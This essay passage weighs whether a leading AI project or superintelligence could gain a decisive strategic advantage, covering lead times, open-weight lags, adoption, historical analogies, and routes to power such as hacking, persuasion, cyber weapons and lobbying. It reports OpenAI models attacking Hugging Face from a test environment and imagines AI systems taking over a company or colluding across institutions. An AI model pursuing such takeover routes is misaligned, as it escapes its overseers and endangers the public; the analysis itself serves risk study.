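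For example, a project that is 36 ideas ahead of a follower gaining 12 ideas a year has a three-year lead. If public research speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 120 ideas a year and reaches the leader's old position in less than four months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

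A commenter asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas, in which case the shrinking lead in time wouldn't matter. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". In his example, the project starts with a tenth of the 30-year lead it needs and ends with a tenth of the three-year lead it then needs, so acceleration by itself brings it no closer to a decisive advantage. It would have to produce a large share of the world's progress and keep it secret. He guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably do enough, but he didn't base that figure on a calculation.

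### How quickly others catch up

How far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed models is a rough measure of how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average, slightly longer than when Epoch last measured the gap in October 2025. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

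Other tests give longer lags. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, argues from private tests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. Some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. A test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture gave a lag of about seven months. Even with a seven-month lead, the leader would be only 3.4 times ahead on a measure that doubles every four months.

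These lags come from a period when the leading companies sold access to their best models. Followers could train on the models' outputs, read the leaders' papers and hire their staff. Kokotajlo expected the leaders to "go quiet" once AI research began to speed up, and to hoard their own discoveries while still using everyone else's. Followers would then be unable to distill the newest models, and outsiders would be unable to measure the gap. He thought investors or governments could support a silent project for about five years, and pointed out that DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year. Data centers that cost $57 billion per gigawatt make such a project much harder to fund without customers.

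A follower that downloads the leader's model also needs chips to run it. With a hundredth of the leader's compute, it can run only a hundredth as many copies.

### Between a model and its use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think the race between models matters less than this suggests. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, long after it is developed, and that institutions have many chances to intervene in between. They think this is true even for an AI that improves itself. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan describes a "Big gap between models and products".

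Their evidence includes a review of about 50 systems that predict what individuals will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because complicated models are hard to test for safety. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. They also cite a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

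In the study behind that finding, the estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Its figures are two years old, so they are a poor guide to how much work AI does now, but they show that a technology can be popular well before it has much economic effect.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, forecasts rapid AI progress. While hospitals were still testing official tools, doctors started asking ChatGPT. In one survey the reply cites, 76 per cent of doctors were using it for clinical decisions. More importantly, the group's scenario requires only AI laboratories, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. A laboratory can use its newest model the day training finishes, without a regulator's approval.

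A decisive advantage mostly doesn't depend on wide adoption of AI, since taking over a government doesn't require modernising every hospital. Risk can also begin before deployment, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while still in a test environment. But slow adoption limits how much money a leader can earn, and armies have to build and test weapons before they can use them.

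### Fleets, aircraft and conquistadors

History offers some support for the idea that modest leads can be decisive. Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo system, which chess players use to rate their strength. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−400/400)) = 0.91,

or about a 90 per cent chance of winning. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state was more than 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought a single ship of the new type could have beaten an entire old fleet. In a fight between aircraft built 30 years apart, the newer ones would be limited mainly by their ammunition.

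These comparisons set a state against the past, but its actual rivals were usually only a few years behind. In March 1862 a Confederate ironclad destroyed two wooden Union warships in an afternoon, but a Union ironclad arrived that night and fought it to a draw the next day. Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the designs out. Kokotajlo answers that technology leaks far more from an economy than from a single company. He also notes that the Soviet Union, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, needed another four years to build its bomb, but by his own reckoning, four years at the pace of progress then was well short of a decisive lead.

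People who think a lead could be decisive often cite the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do so in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI might need to be far better than people in only one or two respects, because some groups of humans have dominated others with fairly small advantages in technology and planning, even though their brains were the same. They expect an AI's advantages to be much larger. A transistor can switch billions of times a second and a neuron fires at most about a hundred times, so even if reproducing each neural signal took a thousand operations in sequence, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. That is an estimate of what physics permits, whereas the speed calculated earlier for a language model on ordinary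 chips was about a hundred times that of speech.

Readers in Grace's group had already argued about the conquistadors. One thought it was telling that a few hundred men had twice conquered empires of millions, first under Cortés and then under Pizarro. Others pointed to the diseases the Spanish carried, the rulers they took hostage and the many local rebels who joined them. Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, one of them advised by the AI.

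In the conquests, the Spanish lead seems to have mattered so much because their enemies were divided. A similar lead against a united opponent might have achieved little. These examples were also chosen because they succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with much the same equipment as Cortés and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived.

### Money and weapons

Bostrom thought an AI might develop six "superpowers": self-improvement, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that he reaches this list by changing what "intelligence" means. An AI that is only good at prediction and planning isn't necessarily good at persuasion or laboratory science. This objection matters for systems that excel in a few fields, but it doesn't apply to a superintelligence as defined here, which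 is already far better than people in nearly all fields. The critique accepts that such a system would very probably have all six powers.

Earning money is the slowest and most visible of these. Christiano calculated in Grace's discussion that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to compete with the rest of the world. That would bring its output to $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of what the world produces. Budgets have grown since 2014, and a company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold increase to reach the same output.

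A company with 0.1 per cent of world output that doubled its output every year, while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, would need over ten years to produce half of the world's output. If it doubled every four months, it would need about three years and four months. Governments would have noticed long before then, and Christiano thought they were more likely to seize the company's assets than the company was to seize theirs.

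Another participant answered that a project doesn't need half the economy if it can overpower the world's armies, which cost far less. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which AI compresses a century of progress into a decade. The last century's inventions included radar, jet aircraft and the atomic bomb. At that pace, a one-year lead would be worth ten years of ordinary progress, and a three-year lead would be worth the 30 years that Kokotajlo considered decisive.

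After designing new weapons, the leader would still have to manufacture them in large numbers, and factories are hard to hide and slow to build. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, lists drone swarms and "decisive cyber weapons" among the possible ways to dominate militarily. Cyber weapons don't need factories, because the leader can make and use them with the computers it already has.

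### Hacking and persuasion

The July attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into real companies. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

Real attempts to break into a system aren't independent, because a security team that notices one will change its defences before the next. An AI that does break in may not keep control, because the owners can disconnect the system. It might therefore do serious damage, and perhaps steal compute, but be unable to keep what it had taken.

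Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, expect defenders to benefit from the same tools as attackers. People assisted by AI could write much more software with a mathematical proof of security. Open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind the leader in cyber capabilities, so most defenders would have roughly the leader's present tools within that time, but the leader could do a lot before then. AI Futures Project adds that ordinary security works because most attackers give up fairly easily. National intelligence agencies keep trying, and organisations that have to worry about them also vet their own employees. If an AI is in effect an employee, security also has to include checking its loyalty.

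Persuasion might give an AI a decisive advantage without its having to outcompete human institutions. Barak and Edelman are sceptical, citing the difficulty of talking a child out of a toy as an example of how little greater intelligence helps. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

AI Futures Project sees no reason why the best human persuaders should mark the limit of persuasion. It argues that somebody who had only ever known one village couldn't have predicted a Steve Jobs or a Ronald Reagan. That is a fair point about the limit, but even a brilliant persuader would find it harder to get people to hand over a company or an army than to win a sale or a vote, because colleagues can object and procedures require several signatures.

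But an AI could try its arguments on millions of people and learn from the results within hours. Kokotajlo imagined a company taking over the United States government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery", probably after its own AI had taken over the company. Such a campaign would need to persuade only a few well-placed people, who might gain from it personally.

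### Planning in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman's main argument is that superior intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy, because the world is too chaotic. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast starts at ε and doubles every τ days, it reaches a size Δ, at which the forecast is useless, after

t = τ × log₂(Δ/ε)

days. With errors that double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only 20 days. A million times more accuracy adds 40. Beyond some horizon, a superintelligence would do little better than a simple rule of thumb.

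Barak and Edelman find a similar pattern among people. On Swedish army entrance tests, doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 above, and members of parliament 0.7, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman argue, companies would hire smarter chief executives. But people also choose leaders for trust, looks and connections, and differences among Swedes are weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

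A better reply to the argument from chaos is that a strategist doesn't need a long forecast if it can correct its course often. Suppose errors in a plan double every day. A system that replans every hour lets them grow by 3 per cent between corrections, while a committee that meets weekly lets them grow 128-fold. An unpredictable world might therefore favour a fast planner over a slow one. Unpredictability would still rule out elaborate schemes in which an AI arranges events ten years in advance.

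Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI with long-term goals, which they accept might exist, would have to beat people who had powerful AI tools for short-term tasks. They ask the reader to imagine two companies, one run by an AI and the other by a person with AI engineers and advisers, and they doubt that the first would have much of an edge. When human institutions use comparable AI, the outcome depends on whether the person in charge can trust the AI advisers and act on their advice quickly enough.

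The essay predicted that short-term tools would remain dominant, partly because it is hard to train models on long tasks. If every action has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a random attempt gets through a thousand actions about once in 23,000 tries, so the model rarely receives a reward to learn from. Developers have made more progress on long tasks than the essay predicted, and models can now finish some that take a skilled person 16 hours, though that is still far short of running a company for ten years. A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works, and general doubts about such strategies don't rule that out.

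Narayanan and Kapoor also think that teams of trained people using simple software are already close to the best possible accuracy in forecasting questions such as who will win an election. AI Futures Project concedes that there may not be much room left for improvement, but points out that someone making the same judgement in 1980 would have picked professional pundits as the limit, and that the best amateur forecasters have since surpassed them.

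### Waiting for experiments

Some knowledge comes only from trying things, which takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars also improved through practice, but over more than two decades, because developers couldn't safely put thousands of unsafe cars on the road to collect data. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress in medicine and economic policy, where societies won't allow an AI to experiment freely on people.

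AI Futures Project answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, that self-driving cars needed two decades because their software learned inefficiently, and that a better learner would need less practice. This argument is strong for driving, where teenagers' quick learning shows that the cars had enough data, but weaker for a drug whose side effects appear after five years. A better scientist might raise the share of drugs that work from a tenth to half, which would cut the number of trials per success from ten to two, but each trial would take just as long.

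AI Futures Project suggests that an AI might need few formal experiments to learn about people. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a system that learned efficiently enough could find out a lot from them. But conversations mostly show how people behave under present conditions. To learn how a new tax changes their behaviour, an AI would probably still have to wait for a government to introduce one.

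The need for experiments slows some routes to power much more than others. An attacker can test malicious software in seconds and see within a day whether a message persuades people. Testing new materials and medicines takes months or years. A system that moved quickly would therefore probably rely on hacking, persuasion and existing weapons. Institutions have more reason to watch for those than for technologies based on unknown physics.

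### Whether others combine in time

Two followers that are each half as capable as the leader can match it together if their efforts add up. Their efforts add up when the task is to search for software flaws or build drones, but not when it is a long chain of reasoning that only the leader's model can complete. A coalition also needs time to form. Governments might take about six months to agree on an agenda, and in the example with r = 1.5, the leader's ratio rises from 3 to 12 in that time.

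Christiano expects coalitions to form because a technology is worth more to its owner when more people use it. He argues that even in wartime, allies share their technology until only a handful of factions remain. Kokotajlo thinks sharing AI research would be harder, because the research depends on a small number of gifted people who talk face to face. He adds that a coalition that pooled its research would itself be a single project controlled by a few people.

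States have failed before to agree on international control of a powerful technology. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all nuclear technology under an international body. One of Grace's readers recalled that the Soviet Union refused because the communist countries could be outvoted in the United Nations. Bostrom expected governments that took an intelligence explosion seriously to monitor the leading projects or take them over. That would prevent a company from gaining a decisive advantage, but it might give the state one. Christiano found it plausible that a major power, but not a company, could get far enough ahead to win a war easily.

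Bostrom also thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. People in charge of a project worry about failure and disagree among themselves. The United States didn't attack Soviet cities while it alone had nuclear weapons. An AI that cared only about the expected result might accept an even chance of destruction.

Most of this assumes that the leader is on one side and the institutions are on the other. In the discussion of his review, Kokotajlo described a case that worried him more, in which AI systems already working for many different institutions form a coalition with each other. No single system would then need a lead over the rest. This could happen even if the institutions had kept pace with each other, and an alliance of institutions would be of little use if it relied on the same systems.
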